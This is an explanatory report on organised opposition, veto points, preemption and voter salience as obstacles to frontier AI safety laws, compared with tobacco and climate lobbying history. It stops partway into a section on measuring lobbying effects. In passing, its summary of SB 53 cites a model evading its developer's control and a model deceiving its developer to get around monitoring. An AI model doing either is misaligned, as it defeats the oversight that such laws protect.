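# Obstacles to passing frontier AI safety legislation: organised opposition, news coverage and voter priorities

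## What frontier AI safety bills ask for and where they can be stopped

Frontier AI safety legislation requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess, disclose or limit the risk of catastrophic harm. Legislators in the United States and Europe began drafting such laws in earnest in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Union enacted rules in 2024. In September of that year, California's governor vetoed the first major American bill, but he signed a narrower one a year later. New York and Illinois then enacted similar laws. Congress has not passed any such legislation.

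An obstacle to such a law is anything that lowers its chance of passing, including lobbying money, a crowded committee calendar and good arguments against the bill. Several of these bills have faced such arguments.

### Which models and which harms

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier" for the most capable foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then serve many different applications. The models that fit this description change over time. Companies must be able to check whether a law applies to them before they start training, so legislators have mostly relied on two proxies, the computation used in training and the developer's revenue. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic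 operations. Its heavier duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The EU's thresholds are lower. Its basic duties start at 10^23 operations and its heaviest at 10^25, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The EU's AI Office can also designate smaller models individually. In May 2026, CSIS consulted estimates by the research group Epoch AI that listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

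A model's size is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is, and Governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, California's first frontier AI safety bill. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The legislature partly conceded the point in SB 53, whose findings leave smaller developers to future legislation.

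The American bills also define the harm narrowly. In SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
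- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Lost jobs and biased hiring software fall outside this definition. The EU's rules reach further, to large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

Two of the main measures date from the summer of 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, making Illinois the third state with a frontier AI safety law (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. The bill was waiting for a committee hearing in September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), and by late November Trahan was reworking it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026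 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

| Measure | Jurisdiction | Fate by December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Union | Enacted June 2024 | CSIS |
| SB 1047 | California | Vetoed September 2024 | CSIS |
| SB 53 | California | Signed 29 September 2025 | AGORA |
| RAISE Act | New York | Signed December 2025 | CSIS |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Signed 6 July 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | Skadden |
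| FRONTIER Act | US Congress | Introduced 23 July 2026, under revision in November | Lau and colleagues |

### From disclosure to a power to halt

The mildest duty common to these bills is to publish a safety plan. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do when they find them and how they protect the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training, which a thief would need in order to copy the model). They must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. The law forbids materially false statements about the framework, but it lets each company choose its own risk thresholds, so a developer can comply by following a weak plan. Bommasani and colleagues defend disclosure on the grounds that the industry is opaque and later policy needs the evidence.

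The bills also set deadlines for reporting safety incidents. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The deadline is 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. Published accounts of the Illinois deadline conflict. CSIS's comparison, which runs to June 2026, gives 15 days, while Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), published after the signing, gives 72 hours.

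Whistleblower protection bars a company from punishing employees who report dangers. California has it, and Illinois combines it with confidential reporting channels, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. New York's legislators removed it from the RAISE Act, which CSIS considers a missed opportunity because the protection imposes so little burden.

Agreement starts to weaken over outside audits. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own plan, which Illinois will require every year from 2028, or judge whether the plan is good enough, which is much harder. The FRONTIER Act would give the second task to licensed "independent verification organisations" for the very largest developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the test is whether mitigation is adequate for a model's expected benefits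 to outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is not yet an accepted way to measure either the benefits or the risk. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want independent verification to work but warn that much of the knowledge needed to design such bodies does not exist. They also see a conflict of interest when developers commission and pay for their own evaluations. California's legislators added an audit duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

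Liability makes a developer pay for damage its model causes, even if the developer broke no specific rule. Supporters like that regulators don't have to foresee the accident. Critics object that open-ended exposure could deter companies from releasing useful models. The recent bills rely instead on fines for breaking the rules, up to $1 million per violation per day in the FRONTIER Act. Illinois's law creates no private right of action, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so an injured person would have to sue under ordinary tort law.

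The strongest duties concern stopping a model's use. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and an early version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden them to deploy a model that posed too high a risk. None of the three state laws includes either provision. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would bear the burden of proof.

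In CSIS's interpretation, the most demanding bills failed, and the modest ones, which required roughly what leading companies were already doing, became law. This fits most of the cases, but Illinois kept the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped.

### Where a bill can die

A veto point is a stage at which one actor can stop a bill. Illinois's SB 315 shows how many even a popular bill can face. LegiScan's record begins in January 2025, when the bill was referred to the Senate's Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go. The Executive Committee approved it 11 to 0 in March, but it missed its floor vote and in April went back to Assignments, where it stayed for almost 13 months. The bill's official title, "BUSINESS-TECH", is the sort Illinois leaders give to placeholder bills, and floor amendments seem to have added the AI provisions in May 2026, so opposition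 to AI rules was probably not the reason for the delay.

After that, the bill moved quickly. The Senate adopted four amendments and passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May. In the House, it needed a referral from the Rules Committee, a 66 to 29 vote to suspend a procedural rule, and another committee's approval before it passed 110 to 0 on 27 May. Its House sponsor then filed a motion to reconsider the vote, but withdrew the motion two days later. The governor could still have vetoed the bill, although both chambers had passed it by far more than the three-fifths majority that Illinois requires to override a veto.

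Bills are harder to pass in Congress. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft that, Saxena reported, would have gone to as many as eight House committees because it covered subjects from research funding to teacher training. The drafters split it up so that no single committee could hold up all of it. Eleven of the pieces cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where the Republican Brett Guthrie will hand over the chair in January 2027, most likely to the Democrat Frank Pallone (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Bills can also run out of time, because any that have not become law when a Congress ends must start again in the next one.

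A bill that passes the House still faces the filibuster in the Senate. Most bills there need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block one that the majority supports, as Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (2026). Budget bills can pass with 51, but their contents are strictly limited, and safety duties for AI developers would fit those limits poorly. The Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026, which dealt with the electricity costs of AI data centres, passed the House 417 to 3 in September. Days later it fell to this threshold in the Senate, with 57 votes in favour and 43 against, according to KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*. The Democrats who blocked it objected that it only told state regulators to consider making companies pay, which in their view left it optional. Republicans replied that it was a chance to hold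 data centres accountable. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, so they too will be four short of the 60 needed to end debate.

The president can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has already acknowledged that President Donald Trump will not sign everything the new majority wants (News, *As US Democrats look to next era*, 2026).

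Preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides or bars the laws of a lower one, can undo a law that has survived all of these obstacles. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's revision would use floor preemption, which displaces weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in force. States also preempt their own cities. Illinois, for example, reserved AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A reasonable argument for federal preemption is that a developer selling one model nationwide would otherwise have to follow as many as fifty sets of rules.

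### Why blocking is easier than passing

Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one stage. If a bill had to clear six independent stages, with an 80% chance at each, it would become law only about 26% of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). Real stages are linked, and a bill that passes one chamber 110 to 0 is unlikely to fail at the next stage. But this example shows why moderate, scattered opposition can be enough. Opponents also don't have to agree with each other, since one senator may vote no because a bill is too weak and another because it is too strong. The threat of a veto affects a bill even before it passes, because sponsors cut the provisions most likely to provoke one.

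Defenders of this system say it is meant to make passing laws difficult, because a law that must satisfy several independent bodies is less likely to be rushed or to serve one faction. They consider this important for a technology whose risks are still uncertain.

Who uses the veto points depends on who has most at stake. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot to lose organise more easily than large groups whose members each stand to gain a little, because people in a large group can leave the work to someone else. The political scientist James Q. Wilson built on this in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorting policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The costs of safety rules typically fall on a few, while the benefits are spread across many. Wilson thought such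 rules usually needed an "entrepreneur", meaning a politician or campaigner who could rouse an otherwise inactive public.

Fierce industry opposition is poor evidence about whether a bill is good, because developers respond to their own costs rather than to the public benefit. Suppose an audit rule would cost five developers $20 million each and be worth $1 to each of 300 million people. The benefit would be three times the cost. Yet each developer would have $20 million at stake and a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while no citizen would have reason to spend an afternoon writing to a senator. If the benefit were only ten cents per person, the rule would cost more than it was worth, but the developers would lobby just as hard.

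Companies have several ways to do this, including super PACs and front groups. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A front group presents itself as independent while an interested party funds or directs it.

AI only partly fits Olson's and Wilson's pattern. Some developers want rules. Anthropic published its own framework as a recommendation to legislators, and Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers as well as safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. The burden of regulation may also fall on more people than in the textbook case, because a rule that delayed a model would delay a product that many voters already use.

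### Opinion, salience and the news

A diffuse public can still outweigh a concentrated industry if enough people care about the issue. Opinion is the side a person takes on an issue, while salience is how much the issue matters to them, especially when they vote. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers even if development slowed. This result doesn't show how many of them would stop supporting a candidate who disagreed. A legislator who expects them to vote based on grocery prices can oppose the standards with little risk of losing their votes.

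A sudden, visible harm or near miss, known as a focusing event, can quickly push an issue up the political agenda. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House, until then hostile to AI regulation, briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June made participation voluntary.

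Most people learn about such events, and about the bills that follow them, from the news. Journalists commonly follow a balance norm, giving each side of a dispute comparable space. This protects readers from a reporter's own preferences and is usually fair on questions of values, but it produces false balance when coverage makes expert opinion look more evenly divided than it is. It is not obvious that this has happened with AI because, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, experts disagree about how probable the severe harms are. An article that quotes one alarmed researcher and one calm one may represent the field accurately.

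## How tobacco companies delayed regulation, 1953 to 2009

Tobacco is the usual example of an industry delaying regulation. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but Congress did not give a federal agency broad power to regulate cigarettes until 2009. Historians know how the companies used those years because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal papers.

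### Paying for doubt

In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they ran an advertisement titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that authorities saw no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and they promised to pay for research through a new committee. An American Cancer Society study that year found that smokers died at a 52% higher rate than nonsmokers. Bommasani and colleagues, who use tobacco as a case study, write that the manufacturers' privately funded research confirmed the danger while their public statements stressed uncertainty.

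Much of the research the committee funded was genuine science, but it tended to concern basic biology or other possible causes of cancer, so it rarely bore on whether cigarettes killed people. It still let a spokesman say truthfully that scientists were looking into the matter. A reporter following the balance norm would print that statement beside the latest finding against cigarettes, which gave legislators who preferred not to act a respectable reason to wait. The companies could therefore encourage delay without persuading anyone that smoking was safe. In a 1969 memo, an executive at the manufacturer Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind.

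Some of the early doubt that smoking caused cancer was honest. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who also advised the industry, argued in the late 1950s that a gene might dispose people both to smoke and to develop cancer. By 1964 the evidence had largely refuted this argument, but the companies went on disputing the science for decades. They also denied through the 1980s that nicotine was addictive. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes an internal memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, that gave a legal reason for this denial: a company could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted.

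### Front groups and smokers' rights groups

Cigarette companies were poor advocates for themselves, so they looked for others to speak for them. From the late 1980s they tried to organise smokers in the United States and at least ten European countries, as Smith and Malone (2003) describe, and R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris each directed an American group. The public relations firm Burson-Marsteller set up Philip Morris's group, the National Smokers Alliance, in 1993 with the company's money. The alliance campaigned across the country against tobacco taxes and strict regulation from 1994 to 1999, but only some of its campaigns succeeded, according to *Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007).

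These groups had real members. Tim Hyde of R.J. Reynolds wrote in January 1994 that California Smokers' Rights, which his company had "fostered", had 8,000 paying members and its own money in the bank, but that people still accused it of being a front. The members sincerely wanted to smoke in restaurants, but the deception was in hiding who had recruited them and who paid for the campaign.

The industry also worked through local business groups. The fullest account is *Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach, 2000), a history of the fight in California. Stanton Glantz was a leading campaigner against the industry, so the book's judgements lean against it, but the book quotes company memos at length. In Placer County in 1991, employees of a political consultant working for the industry ran a meeting for restaurant owners and others who might speak against a smoking ordinance. They handed out instructions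 for opposing it and told people to deny that tobacco companies were helping. Days later the county supervisors rejected the ordinance 3 to 2 and passed a weaker one. The next year a Tobacco Institute executive listed what such campaigns needed, including a way to make it harder for the industry's opponents to say that only out-of-state tobacco companies objected.

The tobacco industry's use of front groups failed when voters learned who was behind them. In 1992 the industry spent almost $1.8 million trying to defeat Measure G, an ordinance on the ballot in Sacramento County. In a survey for the measure's supporters, 48% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for it if they knew that the business group opposing it was a front for tobacco companies. The supporters therefore put much of their effort into telling reporters who was funding the opposition, and the measure passed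 with 56% of the vote.

Restaurant owners reasonably worried about losing customers, but the industry's evidence for this was weak. In a 1993 study sponsored by a San Diego tavern and restaurant association, the accounting firm Price Waterhouse claimed that a statewide smoking ban would put 82,000 jobs at risk. The California Restaurant Association, which supported the ban, hired a rival firm to check the study. That firm found that Price Waterhouse had left out its own finding that more than 61% of the businesses surveyed expected the ban to increase sales or have no effect on them.

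### Weaker laws from higher up

The companies' third method was preemption. In 1965 they persuaded Congress to pass a law that required a mild health warning on cigarette packets and barred states and cities from regulating cigarette labels and advertising. This blocked stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones that South Dakota's legislators had been considering.

The industry later used the same approach against local smoking rules. It had strong lobbyists and many allies in state capitals, but it could not fight every one of the hundreds of city councils that began restricting smoking. A single weak state law could override all the local rules in that state and prevent new ones. By the end of 1990, six states had passed such laws.

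At a private meeting in November 1990, Assembly Speaker Willie Brown, California's most powerful legislator, told Philip Morris executives how to get a favourable state tobacco law. A June 1991 memo by the head of the smokeless tobacco companies' trade group recorded his advice that the bill had to preempt local rules while having the "appearance" of a comprehensive scheme. Brown also suggested that the industry seem to oppose it. An industry-drafted bill cleared one committee before somebody leaked the memo to health groups and the press, and the resulting coverage killed the bill.

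Preemption also had supporters with better reasons. The California Restaurant Association wanted one statewide standard because a restaurant in a strict city could lose customers to restaurants just outside it. It backed AB 13, a bill to end smoking in almost all indoor workplaces, on condition that the bill preempt local rules. The main health charities accepted preemption because the state standard was so strict. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights refused, fearing that the industry would later weaken the standard and keep the preemption. In March 1994, a Senate committee changed the bill in almost exactly that way, but the sponsor got the changes reversed.

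The industry's competing bill, AB 996, would have allowed smoking wherever a workplace met a ventilation standard that most building codes already contained. It passed the Assembly 42 to 34 in June 1993. Members who voted for it had received an average of $22,970 from tobacco companies since 1975, compared with $5,693 for members who voted against it. This doesn't prove that the money changed votes, since companies also give to politicians who already agree with them. AB 996 then died in a Senate committee, and Philip Morris turned to a ballot measure.

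### Proposition 188

California lets citizens or companies put a law directly on the ballot if they gather enough signatures. Proposition 188, which Philip Morris proposed in January 1994, closely followed AB 996. It would have let owners allow smoking in sections of nearly all indoor workplaces and let restaurants set aside a quarter of their floor space for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Decision ‘94 / Special Guide to California’s Elections* (1994). It would also have ended every local smoking ban and prevented cities from passing new ones. Supporters argued that owners should set their own policies, that differing local rules confused customers, and that the measure would add restrictions in places that had none.

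The campaign promoted its proposed state law as a health measure. Its committee called itself Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. It phoned voters to ask whether they would support a uniform state law restricting smoking, and mailed a petition to those who said yes. The committee needed 385,000 signatures and submitted 607,000.

R.J. Reynolds executives had doubted from the start that the measure could pass. In August they described the plan as "a kind of stealth campaign", with 15 million pieces of mail and no television. The committee had an unlisted telephone number and refused to take part in public debates. The League of Women Voters had to cancel a broadcast debate because its rules required it to hear both sides before taking a position. The balance norm helped the industry in an unusual way here, because reporters wanted a dispute with two sides and had less of a story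 when one side would not speak.

In a mid-July poll, voters favoured the measure by 52% to 38%. By mid-September they were evenly divided, and on 8 November they rejected it by 71% to 29%. Tobacco companies had spent $18 million, outspending their opponents 18 to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Industry Power May Go Up in Smoke, Foes Say*. That ratio evidently leaves out a $4 million advertising campaign by the California Wellness Foundation, a charity, which began on 17 October. The foundation took no position, but its advertisements set out the arguments for and against the measure and named each side's main donors. If the foundation's $4 million is counted as spending against the measure, the ratio falls to under four to one.

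The newspaper said support collapsed once voters realised who was funding the measure. *The defeat of Philip Morris' 'California Uniform Tobacco Control Act'* (Macdonald, Aguinaga and Glantz, 1997) also credits the health groups' decision to publicise the industry's backing. In KFF's *Statewide Surveys of Californians on Public Attitudes* (1994), a survey of 1,000 people who had voted, 77% had seen or heard advertisements for the measure, and 85% of those knew that tobacco interests were its main funders.

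But this can't be the whole explanation, because Proposition 188 had lost its lead a month before the foundation's advertisements began. Governor Pete Wilson had signed AB 13 on 21 July. Until then, someone who disliked smoke could see Proposition 188 as an improvement on the existing law, but afterwards it would have relaxed AB 13's rules, which were due to take effect in January. R.J. Reynolds had predicted that the electorate would regroup for this reason. Voters' stated reasons also fit this explanation. Of those who voted no, 38% said they wanted to protect smoke-free places and 22% cited the tobacco industry's sponsorship. Even on election day, 17% of those who voted yes believed it was an anti-smoking measure.

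### The advertising campaign against the McCain bill

The companies did better in Congress four years later. In June 1997 they had agreed with a group of state attorneys general to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept federal regulation of cigarettes, in return for limits on lawsuits against them. Only Congress could grant those limits. Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, wrote a bill that raised the payments to $516 billion, added $1.10 to the price of a packet and gave the companies less protection from lawsuits. The Commerce Committee approved it 19 to 1 on 1 April 1998, and a week later the companies withdrew their support.

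The companies then spent about $40 million on advertising in roughly two months. The advertisements hardly mentioned health and attacked the bill as an enormous tax increase that would create new bureaucracies and a black market in cigarettes. Part of this criticism was fair, because smokers had lower incomes than average and would have paid most of the cost. On 17 June, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 needed, and the bill died.

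The effect of the advertisements is hard to judge because senators had also loaded the bill with amendments on tax cuts and illegal drugs. Glantz and Balbach attribute the defeat to Congress strengthening the health provisions until the industry and its allies turned on the bill. The companies also faced an easier task than they had with Proposition 188 in California, where they had to win over a majority of voters to change the law. In the Senate they only had to keep the other side below 60 votes, so a message that gave wavering senators a reason to vote no was enough.

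### What broke the resistance

Tobacco companies suffered their early defeats over local ordinances. They had argued that adults were free to risk their own health, but that argument did not cover the harm secondhand smoke did to others. In 1978 a polling firm warned the Tobacco Institute that public concern about secondhand smoke was the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced. Local councillors listened to their neighbours more than to visiting lobbyists, and between 1989 and January 1995 Californian communities passed or strengthened 195 ordinances. Campaigners also had money from Proposition 99, which voters had approved in 1988. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a packet and set aside a fifth of the revenue, over $100 million a year, for health education. In an undated memo, Philip Morris called the local organisations that grew up with this money its biggest challenge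 in the state.

Internal documents then made the companies' denials very hard to sustain. In 1994 an anonymous sender posted about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson papers to Glantz. Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, later used a lawsuit to force the release of millions more from across the industry.

Humphrey's was one of more than forty state lawsuits. Juries had usually sided with the companies against individual smokers, who had chosen to smoke, but the states had made no such choice and were suing to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. Four states settled separately. In November 1998 the four largest companies settled with the other 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years. The companies also accepted limits on advertising and closed the Tobacco Institute and their research council.

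The settlement still left cigarettes without a federal regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had claimed authority over them in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Congress granted that authority in June 2009 by passing the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, with votes of 307 to 97 in the House and 79 to 17 in the Senate. The act let the FDA regulate the contents and marketing of cigarettes, but not ban them or reduce their nicotine to zero.

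Philip Morris supported the act. According to *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, the company's chief executive had decided in late 1997 that it was "out of alignment" with society and needed to appear responsible. The company now wanted predictable federal rules. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the act, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris had about half the American market, so limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller brands to win its customers. Both accounts of its motives may be true, but the act's value to the public doesn't depend on either. The main health charities also supported the act.

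The 45-year delay had other causes besides the companies. Tens of millions of Americans smoked, tobacco-growing states had senior members in Congress, and many people sincerely believed that smoking was nobody else's business.

### The comparison with AI

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that calls to wait for better evidence about AI risk could delay regulation, as similar calls did with tobacco. They ask readers to guess the source of three quotations that warn against acting on weak evidence. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing California's SB 1047.

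Casper and colleagues' main argument doesn't depend on the resemblance. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Without process rules, companies decide what outsiders learn, and lawyers advise them not to record dangers in documents that might turn up in court. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

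The quotations are the weaker part of the case, because someone who sincerely thinks the evidence is thin will use much the same words as someone who is stalling. The 1965 testimony looks bad because the Surgeon General had published his report the year before, and no equivalent report settles the dispute over catastrophic AI risk. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as one camp. Their distinction between process and substance is more useful, although they are too quick to call the cost of registering models "practically negligible". A registration form is cheap, but an outside risk assessment may not be, and a duty to publish findings can expose a company to lawsuits.

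Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs that companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments that organisations and individuals had sent to federal agencies about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against one version of the tobacco comparison, but it can't rule out the methods that mattered most to tobacco companies, such as paying for research before anyone cited it and meeting legislators in private.

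Bommasani and colleagues take a narrower lesson from tobacco. The companies knew more about their product's dangers than anyone else and did not have to share it, so the public and legislators made decisions with worse information than they could have had. AI developers likewise know most about what their models can do. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that companies disclose what they know about risks and that independent experts check it, because the tobacco companies distorted even findings that were already public. They also think disclosure can benefit companies, since cigarette makers ended up revealing what they knew anyway, after decades of expensive lawsuits.

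They add that they don't mean to suggest AI companies have the same motives, and the record so far supports that caution. Tobacco companies denied a harm that researchers had already measured. By 1954 anyone could compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers. Catastrophic harm from AI is still largely a forecast, based on tests of what models can do and arguments about what later ones might do. Sceptics may be mistaken, but they are not denying deaths that have already been recorded.

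Several AI companies have also published warnings about their own models. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The next month, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. No cigarette maker in the 1950s published anything comparable about its own product. Such warnings make it harder to argue that the AI industry as a whole is hiding the danger, but they aren't proof of good faith. They also advertise how powerful a product is, and may encourage rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones, a complaint Philip Morris's rivals made in 2009.

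The methods that eventually worked against tobacco would also be difficult to repeat. States could sue the tobacco companies because they could show a court their hospital bills, but a forecast of catastrophe provides no such evidence. A city could ban smoking in its own restaurants, but it can do little about a model that a company develops elsewhere and offers online. Climate change is closer to AI in this respect, because its worst effects were still decades away when Congress began to debate it.

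## How climate bills failed in the US Congress, 1989 to 2010

Climate change became a national political issue in the United States in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. Congress then argued about limits on greenhouse gas emissions for more than two decades. The House passed a national limit once, in 2009, but the Senate never passed one.

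### The Global Climate Coalition

In June 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition to oppose mandatory limits on emissions. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) traced its history through tax filings, congressional testimony and internal papers. The coalition grew from 16 member organisations to 79 in two years. Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45% of the membership, and oil and gas only about 15%. Its recorded spending was $8.3 million, less than half of what tobacco companies spent on Proposition 188 alone.

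The coalition argued that the science was too uncertain to act on, that cutting emissions would damage the economy, and that American cuts would achieve little if developing countries made none. The scientific argument, which resembled the tobacco companies' campaign of doubt, was the weakest. In December 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, concluded that humans were having a discernible influence on the climate. That month the coalition's own scientists told it in a memo that the sceptics' main arguments were wrong. The coalition still joined a campaign accusing Ben Santer, who had led the report's key chapter, of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons. The campaign failed, and governments endorsed the report in July 1996. BP left the coalition that October.

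The other two arguments were more substantial. Limits on emissions would raise energy prices, although the coalition exaggerated by how much. One study it sponsored put the economic cost of President Bill Clinton's climate plan at up to $120 billion, while the White House estimated $7 billion to $12 billion. An economist who worked on several of the coalition's studies later acknowledged that the cost of doing nothing was deliberately left out. The argument about developing countries was even stronger, because a treaty that bound only rich countries could push factories abroad without reducing global emissions. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter within a decade. Supporters of such a treaty replied that rich countries had caused most of the warming so far and could best afford to cut emissions first.

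In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. It advised President Clinton not to sign any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. The coalition had worked with both sponsors, and its head recalled weekly meetings with members of Congress. Brulle concludes that this lobbying contributed to the result. The lobbying can't have been decisive, though, because supporters of strong climate policy such as John Kerry also voted for the resolution.

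The coalition and its allies then launched a $13 million advertising campaign with the theme "It's not global and it won't work". American negotiators accepted the Kyoto Protocol that December anyway, with no limits for developing countries. Ratification required a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Clinton never asked for one. When the coalition tried to raise money for another campaign in 1998, most members saw no need for it because the Senate was already certain to reject the treaty. President George W. Bush abandoned it in March 2001. In June his staff prepared talking points for a meeting with the coalition, including that Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of its members' input. Officials tend to flatter their visitors, so this is weak evidence of the coalition's influence. The coalition disbanded in January 2002.

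### Waxman-Markey

By then some large companies had come to expect emissions limits and wanted to help design them. In 2007 more than two dozen chief executives and several large environmental groups launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) describes in detail. They wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which the government caps total emissions and issues permits that add up to the cap. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't, so the cuts happen where they cost least. Congress had used this method against acid rain in 1990, under a Republican president, and it had cost less than expected.

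The American Clean Energy and Security Act followed in 2009. People usually call it Waxman-Markey, after its Democratic sponsors, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. It would have cut the emissions it covered to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. To win over industry, the sponsors agreed to give away about 60% of the emission permits over the life of the programme, according to *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy* (Meng, 2014). The House passed the bill on 26 June by 219 votes to 212. Forty-four Democrats voted against it, and it would have lost by nine votes if the eight Republicans who supported it had voted no.

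Senators spent the next year looking for a version that could pass. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, joined the effort in November. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won the Democrats' sixtieth seat in a special election in Massachusetts. In April an explosion on a BP oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico made it harder to offer oil-state senators concessions for their votes, and Graham withdrew three days later. On 22 July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, dropped the bill without holding a vote.

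### Measuring the effect of lobbying

*Political lobbying and climate policy*, by the economist Kyle Meng, reports that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on Waxman-Markey, about 14% of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Meng and fellow economist Ashwin Rode estimated how this spending affected the bill's chances.

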